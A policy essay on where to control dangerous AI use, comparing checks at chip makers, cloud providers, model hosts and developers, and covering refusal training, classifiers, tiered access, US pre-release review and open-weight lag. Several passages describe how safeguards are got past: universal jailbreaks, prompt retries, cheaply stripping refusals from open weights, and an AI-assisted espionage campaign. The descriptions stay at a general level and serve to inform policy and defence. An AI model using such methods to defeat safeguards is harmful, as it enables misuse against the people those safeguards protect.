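# Where to control dangerous uses of AI: compute providers, model developers and the value of delay

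## Where AI use can be checked, from chip to answer

People can misuse artificial intelligence (AI) to break into computer networks, run frauds or work towards a biological weapon. To get answers from a model, they rely on several companies. One company trained the model, another may run it, and others rent out the machines or make the chips inside them. All of them could do some checking, but each knows different things about a customer and can refuse different things. A government that wants to control dangerous uses has to decide which company should check what.

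In December 2026 Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called on US lawmakers to require government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also called for wider know-your-customer checks, which verify who a customer is and who stands behind the customer. Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves*, lists cloud companies' duty to make these checks among the steps against misuse. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) presents the same duty as part of an effort to curb harmful AI development by US rivals. These aims are separate, because a rule that slows a rival state's AI industry may do nothing about a fraudster at home. Governments wrote most of the existing law on chips and cloud computing with rival states in mind.

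The dispute over where to check AI use continues because different parties have the knowledge and the leverage that checks require. A model's operator can read what people ask it, but has no control over someone who downloads another model and runs it at home. Companies that sell or rent out chips have leverage over anyone who needs a lot of them, though they normally can't read the data those chips process.

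### Training, running and changing a model

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to make and run AI models. Training makes a model by having software process a vast body of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that define it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, use tens of thousands of chips at a time for training. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further to change what it does, and takes far less compute.

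Inference is running the finished model to get answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that running a single copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Across all users, though, inference uses more computing power than training. They note that Amazon's cloud division estimated inference at 90% of its workload.

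Someone who wants to misuse AI rarely has to train a large model. They usually only need to query an existing one, or at most fine-tune it. But the law has concentrated on training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the main compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. Neither threshold creates any duties for inference.

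Whether use can be checked also depends on who holds the model's weights. People can use a closed model only through a service that its developer or a licensed host controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it, and *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a study of AI-generated images, points out that doing so on a private machine removes the host's account controls. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) judged open-weight models to be less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

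### One request, followed down the chain

Suppose someone asks a coding assistant to find a way past the login page of a hospital's records system. A security tester working for the hospital could type the same words, and only the user knows for certain what the answer is for. Every company further along the chain has to infer the purpose from evidence such as the request's text, the account's history or the customer's name.

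The assistant is an application that one company has built on another company's model. Its maker can see the user's login, the conversation and usually a means of payment, and can close the account. But it may not be well placed to judge what it sees. Companies in this position are often smaller and less technically capable than model developers, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), although they fit the model to the setting where harm happens. There may be several such companies between the model developer and the user, and no single company controls the whole chain.

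The application passes the text to the model developer or to a host licensed to run the model. This is the last point where anyone routinely handles the request as readable words. Ansari reviewed the documentation for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI service and, less closely, for Amazon's Bedrock. These services tie requests to an account and count the tokens (fragments of words) going in and out, and most also log the region that served the request. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, though some customers can arrange for it to keep nothing. Google's standard period is 90 days.

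A host can refuse service to varying degrees. It can block one answer, cap the number of requests, exclude a country, or suspend a customer.

The host's records also have gaps. The account they list may belong to the maker of a coding assistant rather than the person using it. To trace abuse to its source, the developer xAI has introduced a safety identifier that travels with each request. Authenticating an account also does not verify the user's identity, a distinction Ansari makes explicitly. The region in the log shows where the service admitted and routed the request, but it may not identify the machine that processed it.

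The next place to check is the cloud provider, which rents out computing power from its data centres. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) interviewed six commercial providers for *Governing Through the Cloud* and read the privacy policies of large and small ones. Providers hold the customer's name, billing address, card details and internet addresses. They know which chips the customer rented and for how many hours, and they measure power draw and traffic between machines. They do not normally see the customer's code or data, because they have built their services to keep those private. The provider therefore sees the hospital request as a little more load on a rented machine. Providers routinely shut off customers' whole accounts, but Heim and colleagues found that they cannot pick out and stop one particular model without looking into code or data they have promised not to inspect.

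One company can occupy both positions, as Amazon and Google do by renting out bare chips and also selling access to ready-made models. In the second business, they can see the traffic that a model host sees. A rule for "cloud companies" would therefore have quite different effects depending on which business it covers.

The data centre is hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Satellite images will usually show a building on that scale, though an owner could put one underground or inside another industrial site. The images will not show whether the machines inside are running AI, or which model. Whoever has physical possession can always disconnect the network or the power, but this stops every job running on the chips, including harmless ones.

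The chip maker is furthest from the request. It knows who ordered the chips, how many, and their stated destination. It can refuse the sale, and a government can forbid it. But the chips may end up elsewhere, and The News International mentions reports of Nvidia chips reaching China despite US export bans. Sastry and colleagues observed in 2024 that export controls have to restrict who gets the chips because they cannot restrict what the chips do. They sketched a chip that would slow down or stop unless its digital licence was periodically renewed.

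Checks closer to the chip are less selective but harder to avoid. A host can refuse a question about a hospital login and still answer the next one about a spreadsheet. A chip maker can only refuse the sale, which blocks everything the buyer might have done with the chips. But that refusal also covers models that no host will ever see.

### Who is asking

A check that stops one kind of actor may not stop another, because they differ in money, skill and exposure to the law.

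A lone individual can afford subscriptions, a gaming computer or a few rented chips. An organised group, such as a criminal gang or an extremist movement, pools money and skills and can hide behind false names or front companies. A large company can buy chips by the thousand or sign a long cloud contract, but it has an address, assets and employees who may report wrongdoing, so its own country's courts can usually enforce the law against it. A state can build data centres, direct its own companies, steal models through espionage and ignore other countries' penalties. States, large companies and the richest organised groups are well-resourced actors, meaning they can buy and run their own AI servers.

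Besides size, it matters how many links in the chain an actor controls. A state that runs an open-weight model in its own data centre is the user, the host and the cloud provider at once, and the only outside company left is the one that sold it the chips. Ansari accounts for this by combining three levels of capability with four roles (developer, deployer, end user, and someone who fine-tunes or builds on the model). He rates twenty ways of overseeing inference. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but he rates none as adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself.

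### The founding argument for governing compute

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from universities, research institutes and OpenAI, made what became the standard case for governing AI through compute in February 2024. They argued that compute matters greatly to the most capable models, and that four properties make it easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent. They credit Tim Hwang with seeing the importance of compute as early as 2018.

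Compute is detectable, because large-scale AI needs thousands of chips in big buildings that consume a great deal of power. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. By contrast, anyone can copy an algorithm once it is published, and the US government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method. Compute is also quantifiable, because chips have known speeds and people can count them. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. When the paper appeared, Nvidia designed more than 90% of the graphics chips in data centres, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch firm ASML made the lithography machines that TSMC depended on.

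Quantifiability is the property that lets a regulator write a threshold. The compute in a training run is roughly

*number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running time.*

The paper's figures for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, illustrate this. Training it took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 chip can do 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and might achieve 30% of that in practice. At that rate, training would take about 19 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips running for 39 days. At $5.60 per chip-hour, that would cost roughly $100 million. An individual could not spend that much unnoticed, and few organised groups could afford it.

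This arithmetic concerns training at the frontier, and the paper acknowledges how much lies outside it. Algorithms and chips improve, so any level of capability takes less compute each year, even while the newest models take more. Some specialised models are small from the start. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of the figure for GPT-4, and a dangerous biological model might need no more. Fine-tuning takes even less compute. The paper cites researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's open-weight models with $200 and a single chip. Once a model exists, a few copies can run on hardware that no compute rule would reliably reach.

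They also expected people to evade the controls by smuggling chips, using chips that fall just outside the rules, or renting access abroad. Even successful controls would cause harms, including lost privacy, leaked trade secrets and a dangerous concentration of power over an important resource, so they advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone. They also warned that technical progress would make many of these measures less effective over time.

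Those limits hinder the control of misuse more than the authors' main aim, which was to monitor who builds the most powerful systems. Most misuse happens in inference and fine-tuning, which need less compute than training such systems. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that several of the authors worked at OpenAI and call the resulting suspicion of bias "healthy".

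### Four positions

Many people would put the main controls at model developers, who can read and refuse individual requests. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2023), told the US Senate that the law should require developers to know their customer, their cloud and their content. An explainer by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, describes a version where AI companies vet anyone who wants to use a model's most dangerous capabilities, so that they can help a genuine security firm but refuse an unknown entity in North Korea.

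Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, argue for control at the compute layer, meaning the chips, data centres and cloud services, because a government can find, count and withhold chips but cannot reliably do any of this with algorithms or finished models. The argument appeals most to people who expect some developers to be careless or beyond the reach of the law.

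Others want controls on both compute providers and model developers. Microsoft's 2026 framework combines tests of frontier models with customer checks and further safeguards, and *Governing Through the Cloud* presents the duties of cloud providers as a complement to rules for developers. On this view, each layer catches some of what the other misses, and the practical task is to divide the duties between them.

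The fourth position is that a determined, well-funded actor will get past any safeguard by stealing a model, downloading one or buying the hardware, so checks at either layer only slow such an actor down. Some who hold this position conclude that the checks are not worth the burden on everyone else. Others think the delay justifies the checks, because defenders can use the time.

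## What model developers can see and stop

A model's developer or host can read the hospital request, so its controls can depend on what a request means. Some controls apply when a customer signs up, some while the model is answering, and others over the weeks that follow. The developer of a closed model can also decide who gets to use it, or withhold it from everyone.

### Signing up

A consumer service typically asks new customers for an email address or phone number, and for a payment card if they want a paid plan. The developer can use these details to turn away customers in excluded countries, link later requests to one account and recognise some people it has already banned, but it still doesn't know who is using the account.

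To verify who a customer is, a developer has to ask for an identity document, a company registration or confirmation from an employer. This takes up honest customers' time and reduces their privacy. The check deters casual misuse, mainly because a developer that knows a customer's name can give it to the police. It does much less to deter someone with false papers or a front company, and nothing to deter a person whose real job makes dangerous requests look legitimate.

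AI may weaken identity checks further. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of government tests on more than 30 frontier systems. One set of tests examines whether a model could copy itself to other computers, and the tasks include passing the know-your-customer checks that financial services require. The leading models did best on simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining money and computing power.

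### Refusing a request

Developers train their models to refuse some requests. They write a policy, prepare examples of what the model should answer or decline, and adjust the weights until the model mostly follows the policy. OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment trains the model to reason about the written policy before it answers. Refusal training adds little to the cost of serving each request, and it stops people who ask plainly and give up when the model declines.

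A model deciding whether to refuse a request has little information beyond the conversation, so it may turn away a hospital's own security tester and help an intruder whose request looks routine. Some people also search for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of these requests.

Several developers have added classifiers, which are separate models that score the text entering or leaving the main model. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are an example. An input classifier can stop a request before the main model starts work. An output classifier scores the answer, which helps when a harmless-looking question produces dangerous details. If a score exceeds the developer's threshold, the service blocks the text or passes the conversation to a person for review.

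Classifiers need examples of each kind of harm and some extra computing on every request. Their false alarms are a bigger problem, because misuse is rare. Suppose 100 out of 10 million requests are malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging one harmless request in a thousand. It would block 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the blocked requests would be malicious. The developer could require a higher score before blocking, which would block fewer harmless requests but let more malicious ones through. Every large service faces this trade-off, and it is worst where harmful and legitimate requests look alike.

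### How much effort the safeguards cost an attacker

The UK AI Security Institute works with leading AI companies to test their safeguards. Its experts pose as attackers, and they have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested. The forbidden answers they got this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

But the attacks have become harder to find. The Institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, by trying to get them to help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the earlier system. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

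Friction here means anything that adds time, cost, skill or risk of discovery to a misuse without making it impossible, and hours of expert work measure it directly. Seven hours is about one working day. Even at a few hundred dollars an hour, a specialist would cost a criminal gang only two or three thousand dollars, and a state would hardly notice the expense. The skill is harder to get than the money. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did, and a lone individual with no contacts might never manage it.

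It also matters how long an attack keeps working, because whoever finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it or pass it on. Seven hours of work could give an attacker a month's access if the jailbreak lasts that long, but if the developer fixes each one within a day, the attacker has to find a new one every day. Developers therefore try to find and fix jailbreaks quickly, and some pay outsiders to report them. The Institute's figure covers only the time to find an attack. It doesn't include the time spent replacing jailbreaks that get fixed, or account for the chance that a developer notices the search and bans the account. It also doesn't translate directly into risk, since even a model without safeguards may give answers that are wrong or useless to a novice.

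The seven-hour result also concerns biological misuse, one of the kinds of misuse that safeguards target most heavily. On the same model, the Institute's experts needed much less time to find a jailbreak for requests outside biology. Basic, publicly available attacks worked on some other recent systems, and in some cases models answered malicious requests without a jailbreak. Wider customer permissions, such as the right to fine-tune a hosted model, may create further weaknesses. On open-weight models, users can remove the safeguards cheaply.

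More capable models did not reliably have better safeguards. Using data from a public attack competition, the Institute found that differences in capability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well systems resisted attack (R² = 0.097). It attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the work developers put into building and testing them. Weak safeguards are therefore partly the result of developers' choices, which laws and customers can influence.

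### Watching accounts over time

A person planning a crime with a chatbot will usually send more than one message, and each may look harmless alone. Developers therefore also compare an account's requests over days or weeks and look for accounts that behave alike. Software picks out unusual patterns, and analysts then decide whether each one comes from a break-in or a paid security test. This requires stored logs, so developers have no history to search when a customer has arranged for them to keep nothing.

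The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decisions in each attack. The attackers had lied about who they were and what the work was for.

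The group had already broken into a small number of its targets when Anthropic noticed. Over the next ten days, the company traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Refusal training had failed to stop the group from misusing the model, and monitoring stopped it only after some of the harm had happened.

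The case also shows that well-resourced actors don't always buy their own hardware to avoid checks. Here a state-sponsored group, which presumably could have obtained servers, chose a US company's hosted model and so exposed its work to that company's analysts. One case can't show how often this happens, since groups that run models privately don't appear in any developer's records.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse and work on conventional weapons. The company also found illicit distillation, in which someone trains a competing model on Claude's answers without permission. The users ranged from suspected state-sponsored groups and spyware vendors to criminals and individuals with political motives. *Anthropic's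 Claude misuse report* (Constantin, 2026) lists links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. Some of the operations were large. *Hackers Used Claude to Hunt for Secrets in 1.8 Million Android Apps* (Paganini, 2026) is named after one of the hacking cases.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show how common misuse is or what share of it the company catches. Only one of them, a distillation case, involved its most powerful model classes, Fable and Mythos. Possible explanations include stronger safeguards on those models, their short time on the market, and misuse that Anthropic failed to detect.

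The company's analysts also concluded that attackers gain more from using AI throughout an attack than from having it write exploits, the code that takes advantage of a software flaw. AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer people. A classifier that looks for exploit code would miss much of this activity, because sorting stolen files or researching a company's staff resembles ordinary office work. Monitoring over time has a better chance of catching it.

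Once analysts are confident that an account is being misused, they can ban it, which ends that customer's access immediately without affecting other customers. But the person can try again under another name or go to a competitor. Reporting the case to the authorities can have a more lasting effect, because police can arrest people and intelligence agencies can warn victims. Anthropic shared intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate", a phrase that leaves the decision to Anthropic. A report is less useful when the developer has only an account name and a card number, or when the people responsible work for a foreign state.

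### Giving vetted users more

The UK AI Security Institute notes that safeguards against misuse are easier to build when the capability involved has few harmless uses. Computer security skills have many, so blocking every request that could help an attacker would also take a useful tool away from defenders. An alternative is tiered access, where the public gets a restricted version of a model or its answers and vetted users get a less restricted one.

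Anthropic's models are an example of tiered access. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes Claude Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5. Tiered access gives a security firm a reason to hand over its documents, because passing the identity check gets it broader access. The developer still has to monitor vetted accounts, because employees can turn dishonest and thieves can steal passwords. It also has to decide how to treat skilled people without a large employer, such as volunteers who maintain free software.

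*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal for biology. It covers biological design tools, AI systems that predict the structure of proteins or design new ones. The paper argues that inspecting content works badly here because nobody can reliably tell from a designed sequence what it will do. Users can get around keyword filters, and a search for similarity to known pathogens cannot catch a design that resembles none of them. Databases of protein function are incomplete, and current methods cannot predict whether a new sequence is toxic or causes disease. The host of such a tool can either restrict it so heavily that research suffers or let dangerous designs through.

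The UK AI Security Institute found that biology is among the best-defended areas, but it tested general chatbots. Users ask a chatbot in words for help with a forbidden procedure, so a classifier can learn to recognise the topic. A protein design tool may return only a string of letters representing amino acids, and a filter that works well on chatbots may be of little use there.

Feldman and colleagues would therefore start with the user. Their three-tier plan borrows from the rules against money laundering, under which banks verify customers and then watch their transactions for anything suspicious.

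In the first, a scientist applies for access through a university, company or other research institution. The institution confirms the person's identity and role and vouches for the project. The tool's host decides which institutions to trust and requires more of them for riskier tools. It might require little for a small protein model, but open a system that can design whole genomes only to institutions with proven oversight. Institutions could sponsor independent researchers and would be responsible for them. Hosts would refuse anyone convicted under biological weapons laws or named on existing US lists of sanctioned people, terrorist groups and restricted companies.

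The second tier screens the outputs with the same imperfect tools, but uses the results to prompt a human inquiry. The paper's example is a design that resembles a flu virus. If the user has declared a project on flu vaccines, a reviewer can let the work continue. If the declared project concerns mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, the reviewer has reason to ask questions, and the host can freeze the output in the meantime.

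The third tier follows each user over a longer period and adds up signals such as repeated flagged designs or unusual access patterns. People, rather than software, would decide whether to suspend a user.

Feldman and colleagues think scientists would accept the extra step because they already need approval for laboratory work and grants. Most designs also have no practical use until someone tests them in a laboratory, which usually requires an institution anyway. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is weaker for general chatbots, which have many legitimate users who don't belong to an institution.

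The proposal would make misuse easier to trace, but the paper presents no trial of it. It is weakest against a qualified scientist with a real post and a plausible project, who would pass the first tier and might know how to keep the declared purpose consistent with the designs. Institutions may also vet carelessly if they expect no consequences. Feldman and colleagues suggest cutting off the whole institution's access as a penalty, but hosts might hesitate to do this because it would punish many innocent people.

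### Holding a model back

A developer can also delay a model or give it to only a few customers. This requires testing before release and a company willing to lose sales because of the results. For a closed model it is the most complete control, since people without access can't jailbreak the model. It is also the least selective, and it works only while the developer keeps the weights secure and no one else offers a comparable model.

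The US government now takes part in these decisions. CAISI, the federal centre for testing AI, already had voluntary agreements with major developers to examine models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank, traces the government's newer process to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model posed serious cybersecurity dangers.

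On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before release. Under the order, national security agencies build classified tests of a model's hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model passes the threshold for a "covered frontier model". If it does, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to "trusted partners", who get it early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. A rejected draft from May had allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

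Participation is voluntary. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, the order expressly rules out using it to require a licence or any other permission to release a model, but refusing to participate could still bring national security scrutiny and damage a company's reputation.

That month, before anyone had put the order into practice, the administration imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that the controls blocked the models' release, while the Brennan Center describes them as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk intelligence firm RANE, reports that OpenAI objected to making such a process the "long-term default".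 RANE warns that restrictions like these could slow American companies and help Chinese ones sell competing models.

A ban on foreign users may hinder a rival state, but it does little against misuse at home and shuts out legitimate users such as a hospital in France. The classified tests address misuse more directly, but they cover only hacking, so a model could pass them and still give dangerous help in biology.

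It is hard to judge how well the review works because the government has kept the details secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that officials had finished the voluntary framework in August without publishing it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether a participating developer could also share its model with other governments. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that approval had become "almost vibes-based".

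The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies two flaws in the order. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. The order also has no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, although the status brings early access to the most capable models. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, check the assessments. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and the national standards institute would publish the criteria for partners. An extra assessor would take more time and money, but the Federation thinks this is manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and government contracts.

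On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a further voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

Anthropic then voluntarily paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the pause in an essay of 30 November. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the reason, which was that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The company had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

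CyberScoop combines this pause with a separate delay announced in the same essay. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no specific incident prompted the decision. The release pause depends on the state of the classifiers and has no fixed end.

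The pause is strong evidence of the limits of classifiers, because Anthropic loses money by admitting them. It also fits the UK AI Security Institute's finding that safeguards don't improve automatically as models do. But Anthropic decides for itself when its classifiers are good enough. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outside evaluators now work inside the company with access like an employee's. They may be able to test that judgement. Anthropic's existing models stay in use during the pause, which doesn't bind its competitors.

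### Separate companies, separate rules

Each developer sets its own policy and thresholds and decides how much to spend on enforcing them. Someone refused by one service can try another, so protection depends on the effort needed to misuse the least defended model that is good enough for the purpose. If one model takes seven hours to jailbreak and an equally useful one takes ten minutes, the first developer's safeguards barely slow this person down. They still help where the better-defended model is clearly more capable, or where the person doesn't know which services are weak.

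Developers also see only their own customers. A group could write its phishing emails with one company's model and its code with another's, and neither company's analysts would see the whole plan. Companies also don't learn of each other's bans unless someone passes the information on. Anthropic publishes case studies partly so that other developers can recognise the same behaviour on their own services, but a report may appear months after the behaviour it describes.

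Feldman and colleagues propose a faster remedy for biological tools: a shared registry of people and institutions that have lost access because of misuse. Banks already exchange some information about suspicious customers in this way. Feldman and colleagues argue that a registry would also make hosts more willing to ban people, since a host acting alone may fear losing customers to a competitor. Hosts would have to agree on what counts as misuse and verify identities well enough to recognise someone who returns under another name. If one host banned an innocent researcher by mistake, the registry could also lead all the others to deny them access.

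## What developers lose when model weights are public

A registry of banned users works only while those users need a company to run the model for them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a banned user with suitable hardware can run a copy without an account.

### Controls that end with the download

Most of a developer's controls depend on requests passing through its own machines. A person who runs a downloaded copy on a private server sends the developer nothing, so the developer has no logs to search and no account to ban. The developer's classifiers don't screen these requests either, because they are not part of the download. A bank that downloads the model may install its own filters, but a criminal has no reason to.

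The developer can't recall the model either. If testers find a serious weakness in a closed model, its developer can fix it overnight or shut the service down. According to *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable and Mythos after concerns about a jailbreak, and Anthropic had to restrict access for everyone. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one. In its July 2026 analysis *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the closed developer's options as permanently lost once a model's weights are released.

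Refusal training is part of the weights, so it survives the download, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. *The Open-Weight Problem*, a 2026 explainer on biological risk, points out that refusal training teaches a model to decline but leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, puts the cost of removing refusals from one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Only one person has to do this, since others can download the altered copy. Removing refusals sometimes makes a model worse at other tasks.

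### Refusals under test

Evaluators tested several open-weight models in 2026 with their refusal training still in place. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, which was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 requests for hacking help that stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers used public jailbreaks. It refused none of the 10 tasks that asked it to build working exploits for known software flaws without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models CAISI tested.

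AISI met even less resistance in its own hacking tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past these refusals by retrying a few times. CAISI treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on misuse because its testers changed only their prompts, not the weights.

Tech Against Terrorism, a counter-terrorism organisation, tested a wider range of models in the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which it published in July 2026. The pilot covered 23 open-weight and four closed models from developers in the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. The organisation tested 26 of the 152 ways it had listed to misuse AI for terrorism, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Each model answered each written prompt once, without jailbreaks or follow-up questions. The prompts came in three versions, which stated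 a harmful purpose, a research purpose or none.

About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what a web search would return. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and another 15% of the time they warned that the request was dangerous but still answered. Changing the stated purpose from harm to research raised the compliance rate from 17% to 42%. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations.

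Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest in the pilot, so open-weight models did not always do worse. The pilot also included two open-weight models whose refusals other people had already removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Two models are a small sample, and a model that complies may still give a wrong answer. But the comparison suggests that a developer can train an open-weight model to refuse well and still have no protection against a user who removes the refusals.

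### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open-weight models determines how long the strongest capabilities stay behind a developer's controls. The most recent measurement is in *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In October 2026, Epoch found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its hacking index, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. For capability across many fields, it found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026.

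*The Open-Weight Problem* says that open-weight models lag closed ones by roughly three months and that the gap is narrowing. The figure matches Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate, which averaged the lag since January 2023. Newer estimates are mostly longer. They include a May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro by CAISI (2026) and a calculation in *How far behind is open-source AI?* by yaroslavvb (2026), which uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

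| Evaluator | Published | What the estimate covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability, average since January 2023 | 3 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General capability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | General capability, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General capability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
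| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier, and CAISI's put it eight months behind. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and some of those tests are private. V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 97% to 92% on a public set of competition mathematics problems, but lost by 44% to 60% on a private test of rewriting programs in another language. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private ones.

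Evaluators also disagree about when one model has caught up with another. Epoch repeats its estimate many times on resampled test scores and counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the repetitions. This threshold favors the open model. If Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag it reports would grow from four months to six.

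The measured lag between open-weight and closed models can depend on the index used, even for one model in one summer. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from March 2026, but on CAISI's measure of overall capability its nearest match dated from December 2025. The figure also depends on the date of the comparison, because the lag is shortest on the day a strong open-weight model appears and then grows until the next one. Public comparisons also miss the models that closed developers keep unreleased, which include some of their best.

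Three months is therefore at the low end of the estimates, and most of the 2026 figures fall between four and eight months. Only some of the evidence supports the claim that the gap is narrowing. AISI found that the lag in hacking was six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months in mid-2026. But Epoch's average lag for general capability rose from three months to four over a similar period.

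AISI also warned that its result did not show whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. The first sign came in July, when *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, performed well below the newest closed models. On a simulated 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US systems reached 28.5.

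By September, a US developer had reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, a closed model from five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee cites this report, and its chairs conclude that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead in hacking. Five months is close to the other estimates of that lead, though, so the stronger part of their argument is about what the model can do.

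### When a model is dangerous enough to matter

The lag between closed and open-weight models doesn't show whether either is dangerous. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues for judging Chinese systems by their absolute capabilities. An open-weight model that matches a closed one six months later gives criminals the same help, which could be nothing useful or could include help building a weapon. In the latter case, the lag only postpones the problem.

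*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* applies this reasoning to biology. It argues that releasing models above a certain level of capability would cause many deaths in expectation, because today's defences against engineered diseases are weak. Better screening of synthetic DNA orders would reduce that harm, and much stronger defences could eventually remove it. The level at which releasing a model becomes dangerous therefore depends partly on measures that don't involve AI companies.

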